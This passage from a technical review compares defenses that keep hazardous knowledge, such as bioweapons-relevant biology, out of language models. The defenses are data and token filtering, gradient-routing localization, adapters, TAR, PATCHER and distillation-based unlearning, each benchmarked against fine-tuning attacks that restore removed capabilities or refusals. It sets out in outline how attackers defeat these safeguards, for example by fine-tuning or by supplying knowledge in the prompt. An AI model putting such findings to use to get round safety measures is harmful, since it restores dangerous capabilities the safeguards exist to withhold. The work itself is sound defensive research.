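O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Each run used about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP by the usual estimate, more than seven times the compute of GRAM's largest run. The last 50 billion tokens contained extra instructional and specialist text.

Their strictest filter used the keyword list alone and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. Adding the classifier in the final stage reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. Filtering with both the list and the classifier in both stages took 0.83% as much compute as training the model. Less than a third of that went into running the classifier over the corpus. The rest went into preparation, such as generating and labeling examples, and a developer could partly reuse this work for the next model.

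O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP's biology questions to measure what the models had lost. Each question offers four answers, and always picking the longest gets 46% right, so they left out the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they showed no options and compared the probabilities that the model gave to each answer. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

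| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, no options | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when questions came without answer options. When they were shown options, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, perhaps partly because they could rule out implausible answers. Their average score on four general benchmarks, covering academic knowledge, common sense and reading, barely changed with the strictest filter and rose slightly with the others.

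O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the research papers behind WMDP. The filtered models resisted relearning this material for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training methods. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text.

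The attack was small compared with pretraining, though. It took about 17 hours on two data-center GPUs and used 0.06% as many tokens. The attack that fully restored biology in the SGTM model used about 60 times as large a share of that model's pretraining tokens. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more, and suggest that good training data may be harder to get than compute. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, according to their developers.

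Filtering also did little to stop a model from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and the filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, but no defense the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with having the abstract in the prompt.

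For a hosted model, this weakness could be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a searchable database of dual-use documents and blocking it for everyone else. This would provide access tiers without modules, and the developer could correct or extend the database at any time. But a model that has to look up virology probably can't replace one that learned it in training.

### Filtering at frontier developers

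In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an Anthropic experiment that tested six ways of classifying documents for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked best, at 0.96, but running it over the whole corpus would have been too expensive. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

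Yet when Chen and colleagues added Sonnet as a second check, the filtered model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they used to score the classifiers. A high F1 score in testing therefore doesn't guarantee that the filter will work.

The small classifier alone lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the model's margin over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. The filter therefore left two thirds of that margin in place. Performance on the harmless tests, which included ordinary chemistry and biology, did not drop significantly. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and leave its resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

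O'Brien and colleagues add Google to the frontier developers that have publicly mentioned filtering their pretraining data, and for Anthropic they cite the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They note that, as of August 2025, none of these developers had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the results. Filtering therefore has some use in production models, unlike localization, but outsiders can't tell how much safer it makes them.

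### Filtering single tokens

Dangerous knowledge can appear in a document about something else. An article on growing vegetables in water, for example, may have one sentence on the bacteria that cause food poisoning. A document filter has to keep or drop the whole article, while a token filter can drop just that sentence.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried two ways of doing this. In loss masking, the model still reads the target tokens but isn't trained to predict them:

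loss = sum over tokens of keep(token) × prediction loss on that token

Here `keep` is 0 for a target token and 1 for any other. Removal also replaces each target token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. Masking leaves the surrounding text coherent but lets the model learn something about the target tokens from their role in the rest of the passage.

They targeted medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and wanted to preserve biology. To label tokens, they used the internal features of an existing language model to find medical passages in a sample of documents. They then trained a small classifier on that sample and ran it over the whole corpus. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program.

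In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering hurt performance on biology less than document filtering did for the same loss on medical text. Rathi and Radford also compared models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, token removal caused a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medical text, meaning that a model trained on unfiltered data could reach the same loss with 1/7,000 of the compute. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

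The 7,000-fold slowdown is somewhat uncertain and can't be compared directly with GRAM's compute ratios. With training data in proportion to model size, the 1.8-billion-parameter model took about 870 times the compute of the smallest one. An ordinary model with one 7,000th of the larger model's compute would use far less than any that Rathi and Radford report training, so the figure seems to rest on extending their curve well past its lower end. A model that never trains to predict medical words will also give them very low probabilities, which raises its loss even if it retains some understanding of the subject. Rathi and Radford also removed unrelated tokens from the medical test text, so ordinary English didn't dilute the effect as it does in GRAM's averages.

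Rathi and Radford recognize that measuring loss favors their method, and they also tested the largest models with questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, with little or no damage to other subjects. In free responses to common health questions, token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer (the paper gives the factor as 10 in one place and up to 20 in another). One model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. These results show that the filtered models did lose medical ability, whatever the exact slowdown.

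When Rathi and Radford retrained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text, the token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU, the post-hoc method from the SGTM tests, to catch up with an ordinary model. The factor was 3 for loss masking and only 1.5 for document filtering. With every method, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up. The GRAM recovery tests did not establish whether the compute needed for recovery grows in proportion to pretraining compute. For medicine, at sizes up to 1.8 billion parameters, it apparently grows more slowly.

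After refusal training, the token-removal model refused medical questions about twice as often as an ordinary model did, even though a lack of medical knowledge might make them harder to recognize. It still answered general questions, while the document-filtered model refused them almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token filtering helps because the model can tell text it has trained on from text it hasn't. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't rely on them to refuse questions about one branch of a removed subject and attempt questions about another.

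These results also set a higher standard for localization. GRAM labels text by its source and matches models trained on data with whole documents removed, so its results show only that it performs as well as document filtering. No published experiment appears to compare GRAM with token filtering. Localization could use token labels too, but GRAM would then need software that can handle several kinds of text in one sequence.

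Rathi and Radford, like Shilov and colleagues, worry that much larger models might learn a capability from the few examples a filter misses, which could reverse the favorable trend with scale.

### Teaching a filtered model through adapters

A low-rank adapter uses its two small matrices, A and B, to correct one of the matrices in a finished model. If W is the original matrix and x its input, the adapted output is

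W × x + B × A × x

Training changes only A and B. In GRAM's 800-million-parameter model, the MLP's up-projection has 6,400 rows and 1,600 columns, or about 10 million numbers. If A has 128 rows and B has 128 columns, together they have about 1 million. The adapter's rank is then 128, which limits the correction to 128 independent directions, compared with 1,600 for an unrestricted change to W.

Roland and colleagues trained a separate set of adapters for each target domain on the same frozen, filtered base model, mixing in general text to protect general performance. A public version uses the base model alone, while a virology laboratory also gets the virology adapters. Like GRAM, this method confines a capability to removable parameters, but it does so by training them after the base model rather than by masking gradients.

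At 800 million parameters, adapters and GRAM did about equally well at keeping capabilities, removing them and resisting fine-tuning. Their results were also close to each other and to those of filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, except for GRAM's odd virology score at the largest size. These experiments give a developer with good labels and a small amount of target data little reason to prefer gradient routing.

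The methods came apart on the children's stories:

| Compute ratio on | GRAM | Adapters | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Kept target topics | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Removed target topics | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Removed topics after fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The adapters look better at removal, but their lower score on general stories suggests that their base model was simply weaker. The fixed compute budget probably explains most of this weakness. Four of the 48 topics make up about a twelfth of the text if the topics are similar in size, and Roland and colleagues mixed in two general batches for every target batch. Training the adapters would then take about a quarter of the budget and leave three quarters for the base model. In the dual-use experiment, the target domains were only 1% of the general data and the mixture was about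 one to one, so the adapters took only about 2% of the budget.

### When several adapters run together

A laboratory that studies both viruses and radiation may need two target domains at once. When all four domains were switched on in testing, the adapters lost about three times as much general performance as GRAM, and they also got worse in every other category, including virology.

Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for GRAM's advantage here. One possible cause is that the adapters learn the same corrections. Suppose the frozen base model predicts 4 for some feature of technical writing and the right value is 6. Each adapter trains without the others, so each may learn to add the missing 2, and using four together would raise the prediction to 12. In GRAM, the core keeps learning from some of the target text, so it can learn what the domains have in common and leave less for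 each module to duplicate.

A developer could avoid the problem by training a separate set of adapters for each combination of domains. In the 800-million-parameter setup, training the adapters for one domain took about 0.5% of a pretraining run. Four domains have fifteen combinations. If the training for each combination grows in proportion to the number of domains in it, all fifteen would take about 16% of a run, far less than the fifteen extra runs that filtering would require.

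Storage would grow more. If each set also grows with the number of domains it covers, the fifteen sets would hold about 1.6 billion parameters, twice as many as the model itself, while GRAM's four modules hold about 200 million. But customers would probably want only a few of the combinations, so with four domains GRAM's ability to combine modules is convenient but doesn't save much compute. With twenty domains there are about a million combinations, too many for a developer to prepare in advance.

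### How much an adapter can learn

Roland and colleagues caution that their experiments favor adapters, because each domain has little text and the model sees it only once. They cite earlier findings that low-rank adapters may lack the capacity to learn as much as a model can learn during pretraining.

The range of model sizes doesn't settle this, because the adapters grew along with the data. At 50 million parameters, each domain had about four tokens of target text for every parameter in a GRAM module, which is about the size of a set of adapters. At 5 billion parameters, it had only 0.7. The larger adapters thus had more parameters per token, so matching GRAM at that size is little evidence of how well they would work with ten times as much text. A frontier developer might well have that much, especially if the target were all of biology or a large private codebase.

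Freezing the base model could also become a limitation. The model learned its internal features without any virology data, and adapters can adjust how it uses those features but can't rebuild the whole network around a new subject. GRAM trains the core and module together, so the core can develop features that help with both virology and other subjects. Deep specialist skill might depend on these shared features more than predicting research papers does.

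If low rank turned out to be the problem, the developer could fine-tune all the parameters of a copy of the filtered model. On the children's stories, this raised the score on kept topics to 1.03, above both GRAM and filtering, but the score on general stories was only 0.87. The developer would also again have to serve a separate full-sized model for each profile. With two tiers, one for the public and one for all vetted customers, that would mean only one extra model. Rathi and Radford propose a similar arrangement for closed models, and expect that the developer could teach a filtered model the missing material reasonably efficiently.

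### Choosing a method by situation

For a single public model with good labels, filtering is the better choice. It needs no changes to the network or training software and has worked in a larger pretraining run than localization has. Token filtering may also remove more than GRAM does.

The same holds for an open-weights release, where resistance to retraining matters more. Token removal has the best published result against a post-hoc method, though only at 1.8 billion parameters and with medicine as the target. A developer that also wants a private version with the target domain can train adapters on the filtered model and keep them private, though a thief could steal them as easily as a GRAM module.

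The choice between adapters and GRAM is close when a developer offers several access tiers. Adapters let the developer pretrain the base model with ordinary software, and if one set turns out badly, only that set needs retraining. The developer can also train the virology adapters on new papers later without changing the public model. GRAM becomes more attractive as customers want more combinations of domains, or as the target data grows beyond what a small adapter can absorb. The effects of post-training are as uncertain for adapters as for GRAM. Adapters trained on a base model may not work with the assistant the developer makes from it, and adapters trained on the finished assistant may change how it behaves.

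The case for localization is strongest when labels are poor. Adapters don't help here because the base model has already trained on whatever the filter missed. With half the labels missing, adapters did no better than filtering, while GRAM removed far more of the targeted capability. But the filters in that test left every unlabeled document in the training data, and a developer could filter more aggressively. Rathi and Radford found that random label errors quickly weaken a token filter, but that lowering the classifier's threshold recovers much of the lost filtering in large models, though it somewhat reduces general performance. They also found that a token classifier trained on a weaker classifier's labels outperformed the weaker classifier, while a document classifier did not. An aggressive token filter might therefore close part of the gap with GRAM, but nobody appears to have tested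 the two with the same faulty labels.

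## Tamper-resistant training and robust unlearning as alternatives

Filtering and localization require the developer to choose the target domains before pretraining, and adapters need a filtered base model. But a developer may discover a dangerous capability only after pretraining, the most expensive run. Anthropic, for example, says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software flaws. Safeguards applied after pretraining don't change the pretraining run, and the developer of a hosted model can revise them when a new danger appears.

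In tests of RMU and MaxEnt, a short round of fine-tuning brought back most of the capability, which is the usual weakness of such safeguards. Researchers have tried two main remedies. One is to train the finished model to withstand fine-tuning, and the other is to copy its behavior into a new network that never held the hidden knowledge.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which they presented as the first safeguard for language models with strong resistance to many kinds of fine-tuning attack. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, so that the model does badly on the target domain. An outer loop then repeats these steps 750 times:

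1. An inner loop attacks a copy of the model with 64 steps of fine-tuning on target text.
2. The software measures how confidently the attacked copy predicts target text, and computes the gradient that would make it less confident.
3. The software applies that gradient to the original model, together with a second gradient that protects general performance.

The update in the third step is

new θ = θ − η × (λ₁ × tamper gradient at attacked θ + λ₂ × general gradient at θ)

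Here θ denotes the model's parameters, η is the learning rate, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals. TAR approximates the gradient by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the parameters. This saves a lot of computation because an exact calculation would have to trace how a change in the original model affects all 64 steps of the attack.

The measure used in the second step mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to give the attacker a high loss, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of each attack and then fell back. Training for maximum uncertainty instead, as in MaxEnt, eventually blocked the simulated attacker at every step.

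They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, using WMDP's questions on three subjects. They ran 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject, each with 500 steps by default. The table gives the percentage of correct answers (guessing scores 25%), and the last column gives the drop on unrelated subjects.

| Subject | No safeguard | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge lost to TAR |
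|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 12.6 points |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 7.5 points |

The scores after attacks are averages, but a real attacker needs only one attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against attacks that used adapters or some learning rates not included in its training. The average loss of general knowledge, 10.6 points, was also far larger than any loss O'Brien and colleagues saw with filtering.

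### What later tests found

O'Brien and colleagues report that two later evaluations of TAR, by Qi and colleagues and by Che and colleagues, found that models trained with it resisted fine-tuning poorly, wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own experiments because it was delicate and required a lot of computation. They concluded that attackers can consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer.

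Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test since then, *TamperBench*. They applied nine attacks to 21 open-weights models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five with published defenses. They tried 40 settings of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers.

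Every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. The TAR model's worst score was about 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the same chatbot without TAR. But before any attack, the TAR model answered only 18% of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the original. Poor formatting accounted for 8 points of that drop, and wrong answers for the rest. Since specific and convincing answers raise the harmfulness score, TAR's lower score may partly reflect a weaker model.

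Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They then retested two of the seven, Booster and a version of TAR, after tuning each to an attacker limited to 64 steps with 2% harmful data. Both did better on some models. Booster cut the score on one 8-billion-parameter model from 0.56 to 0.07, and the version of TAR cut the score on another from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning a defense this way could help a company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers and can limit what customers do, but it helps little with open weights, where the attacker chooses the number of steps and the share of harmful data.

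Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, undefended models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters scored 0.86 and 0.93, somewhat above 8-billion-parameter models from the same families. So ordinary refusal training doesn't seem to become harder to remove as models get larger.

The benchmark measures only whether a model refuses harmful requests, so its results can't establish how well TAR removes knowledge of biology. Undoing refusal is also much easier than restoring missing knowledge, because the attacker doesn't have to supply any facts.

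### Longer attacks in training

TAR's weakness may come from its simulated attacks being too short. Simulating longer attacks takes a lot of compute, because TAR runs a new attack for every update to the defended model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which reuses each attack many times.

PATCHER attacks a copy of the model for 300 steps and records how far each parameter moved. This list of shifts is the attack vector, δ. Over the next 1,000 steps, the defended model trains on safe answers to harmful requests, with the loss

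α × loss at (θ + δ) + (1 − α) × loss at θ

The first term trains the model to give safe answers after the attack, and the second trains it to give safe answers before the attack. PATCHER set α to 0.5 and repeated the cycle 15 times. This took 4,500 attack steps, whereas running a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defense steps would have taken 4.5 million.

They also derive a bound on how far the approximate gradient can be from the exact one, relative to the size of the exact one:

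relative error ≤ η × [M₁ × T_test + M₂ × G × (T_test − T_train)] + smaller terms

T_train and T_test are the lengths of the simulated and real attacks. M₁ and M₂ measure how sharply the attacker's and defender's losses curve, and G compares the sizes of their gradients. Longer simulated attacks shrink the second term, which is the argument for PATCHER. But the first term grows with the length of the real attack, whatever the defender does. The bound holds only for small learning rates and under simplifying assumptions, so it doesn't prove that a long attack must succeed, but it also doesn't guarantee that the defense will withstand one.

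The main tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. The next table shows how often the attacked model then complied with requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts.

| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Plain safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, also the source of PATCHER's simulated attacks | 56% | 91% | 18% |
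| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70% | 92% | 37% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76% | 97% | 71% |

Training with PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as plain safety training and left the model about as easy to fine-tune for mathematics. Its developers report that it also works on models of up to 8 billion parameters and against some jailbreak prompts, although one automated jailbreak still succeeded about half the time.

Its protection depends heavily on the attacker's data. It was strong when the attacker's examples came from the same dataset as the simulated attacks, but nearly vanished when they came from Toxic-DPO. It also weakened as the attacker used more examples. TAR's scores also warrant some caution, because a rival team chose its settings and the method is known to be delicate.

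PATCHER is probably the best 2026 result of this kind. It withstood 2,000 steps, while several hundred were enough to defeat earlier methods. But it doesn't change the earlier conclusion, because it protects refusals in fairly small models, a change of dataset largely defeats it, and no outside team appears to have tested it.

### Copying an unlearned model

The second remedy is based on the observation that a model's parameters can hold knowledge that doesn't show in its outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show this with a 100-million-parameter model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean. They trained it to imitate a second model, which had seen only English, until the two gave almost identical predictions, even on Korean text. When the researchers then fine-tuned both models on Korean, the first model learned it much faster because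 its parameters still held knowledge of Korean.

A third model, which started from random parameters and imitated the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. This is distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. The student's loss at each position in the text is

sum over tokens of p(token) × log(p(token) ÷ q(token))

where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. If the teacher's unlearning has made it treat every Korean word as about equally likely, the student learns to do the same. Nothing in this loss would lead it to learn Korean.

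A network with two weights shows why this makes an attack harder. Suppose its output is w₁ × w₂ and the dangerous fact is the number 5. The original model has w₁ = 5 and w₂ = 1. Unlearning sets w₂ to 0, which makes the output 0, but w₁ is still 5. An attacker then trains the model on the right answer, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.04. The gradient for w₂ is the error times w₁, or −25, so a single step raises w₂ to 1 and returns the output to 5.

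Suppose a student that started with small random weights has learned to copy the output of 0, and now has w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0. The same attack gives w₂ a gradient of only −0.5. After one step the output is 0.002, and the attacker has to build up both weights from near zero.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the English-only teacher with models trained with three ordinary unlearning methods, including RMU and MaxEnt. The students were much harder to retrain than their teachers in every case, and in some cases nearly as hard to retrain as a filtered model. However, the student's quality depended on the teacher's. In an arithmetic test where multiplication and division were the skills to be unlearned, the RMU teacher solved only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, compared with 80% for the MaxEnt teacher, and the RMU student was also less resistant to retraining.

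Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, and the student could learn from unlabeled text. This makes the method a serious alternative to localization where labels are scarce. But the student copies any unwanted capability that remains in the teacher's outputs. If the unlearning sample contained only English virology papers and the teacher could still predict Russian ones, the student would learn virology from the Russian papers. Lee and colleagues didn't test this kind of gap.

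### What a copy costs

Training a student from scratch takes roughly as much computation as another pretraining run. To save some of it, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

damaged parameters = (1 − α) × unlearned parameters + α × β × random noise

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.21. A higher α destroys more of both the hidden and the wanted knowledge, so the repair takes longer. For Korean, resistance to retraining rose roughly in proportion to the computation used.

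At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a filtered model's resistance with 60% to 80% of the compute. Lee and colleagues count compute in training steps, but each distillation step also runs the teacher. By the usual estimate, that adds 2 operations per parameter to the 6 for training, so the true figure would be about 80% to 107%. This is in addition to the compute used to train the original model.

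If a developer wants one public model and no fuller version, filtering therefore takes only one run, compared with nearly two. With five profiles, one of which keeps everything, four full-strength copies would bring the total to between 4.2 and 5.3 runs. That is about the same as separate filtered runs, and four or five times as much as GRAM. But if the developer already plans to distill a large model into a smaller one for the public, as many do to reduce serving costs, unlearning beforehand would add very little compute.

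The evidence that UNDO matches filtering comes from small models in which the target was a large part of the training data. The results were less impressive when Lee and colleagues applied a mild version (α = 0.25) to Gemma-2-2B, a finished Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It slowed the recovery of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. That is plausible, but confirming it would take much more compute, and without a filtered version of Gemma, nobody can measure how far UNDO fell short of filtering.

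### Localizing knowledge after pretraining

A developer can also try to localize knowledge in a finished model. Schoepf and colleagues introduced one method for this, Redirection for Erasing Memory, in 2025. In Shilov and colleagues' brief description, it adds new neurons to a trained network, moves the unwanted knowledge into them over several rounds, and then removes those neurons. Like gradient routing, it reportedly still works when the developer has identified only half of the harmful examples, whereas filtering fails.

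This resembles the proposal by Jin and colleagues to move hazardous knowledge into new experts, and it would avoid having to choose domains in advance. But the original parameters have already learned the subject, so the method has to remove that knowledge from them. A retraining attack would show how thoroughly it does so.

### Combining safeguards

Filtering and post-training safeguards fail in different ways, which is a reason to use both. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their 6.9-billion-parameter models by altering the models' activations. Circuit breaking combined with adversarial training resisted these attacks better on multiple-choice questions, while filtering resisted them better on questions without answer options. Applying circuit breaking to the filtered models gave more resistance across the attacks than either method alone. The combination also defended against knowledge supplied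 in the prompt, which is filtering's main gap.

The combination still fails against someone with the weights, who can remove the circuit breaking by fine-tuning and then paste the relevant text into the prompt. For open weights, the missing knowledge is probably a more durable defense than the circuit breaking.

O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. In their tests, filtering out harmful content in general did not consistently make models harder to fine-tune into misbehaving. If they are right, a developer would use filtering or localization for virology and still need refusal training, perhaps hardened with something like PATCHER, for everything else.

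There is less evidence on combining these methods with localization. It comes mainly from Cloud and colleagues, who tested gradient routing with RMU in a small model trained on children's stories. The SGTM and GRAM experiments used RMU and MaxEnt only for comparison.

Distillation seems likely to complement capability localization. SGTM's early recovery under attack suggested that ablation had left a little biology knowledge suppressed in the general parameters, and a new student model trained to imitate the ablated model should inherit less of it. The developer could use GRAM to produce several profiles and distill only the one it plans to release openly, though no one has tested this combination.

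### What each approach asks of a developer

The next table compares the approaches. It doesn't rank them because the attacks used to test them differ too much. Most of the results come from the teams that developed the methods.

| Approach | When to decide | Main cost | What it has withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before pretraining | Under 1% extra compute, but a full run for each profile | 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology, at 6.9 billion parameters |
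| Localization | Before pretraining | About 5% extra compute in GRAM's largest run, plus new training software | About the same as filtering: 350 steps to full recovery for SGTM at 254 million parameters, and half a million tokens per domain for GRAM at 800 million |
| TAR | After pretraining | About 10 points of general knowledge | Most 500-step attacks in its developers' tests, but not those of later testers |
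| PATCHER | After pretraining | About 2.25 times the training time of plain safety training | 2,000 steps at 1.5 billion parameters, for refusals only and with familiar attack data |
| Unlearning and distillation | After pretraining | Nearly another pretraining run at full strength | 500 steps at 100 million parameters, about as well as filtering |

Localization has some value as insurance for a developer who isn't sure whether it will ever need a public version without virology. Localizing takes 5% of a run's compute now, while waiting and making a full-strength copy later takes about 90%. On compute alone, localizing is the better choice if the chance of needing that version is above about 6%. This calculation ignores the engineering work, assumes that both methods remove virology equally well, and applies only to dangers the developer foresaw. Waiting is the better choice for a developer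 who will distill the model anyway, because it then adds almost no compute.
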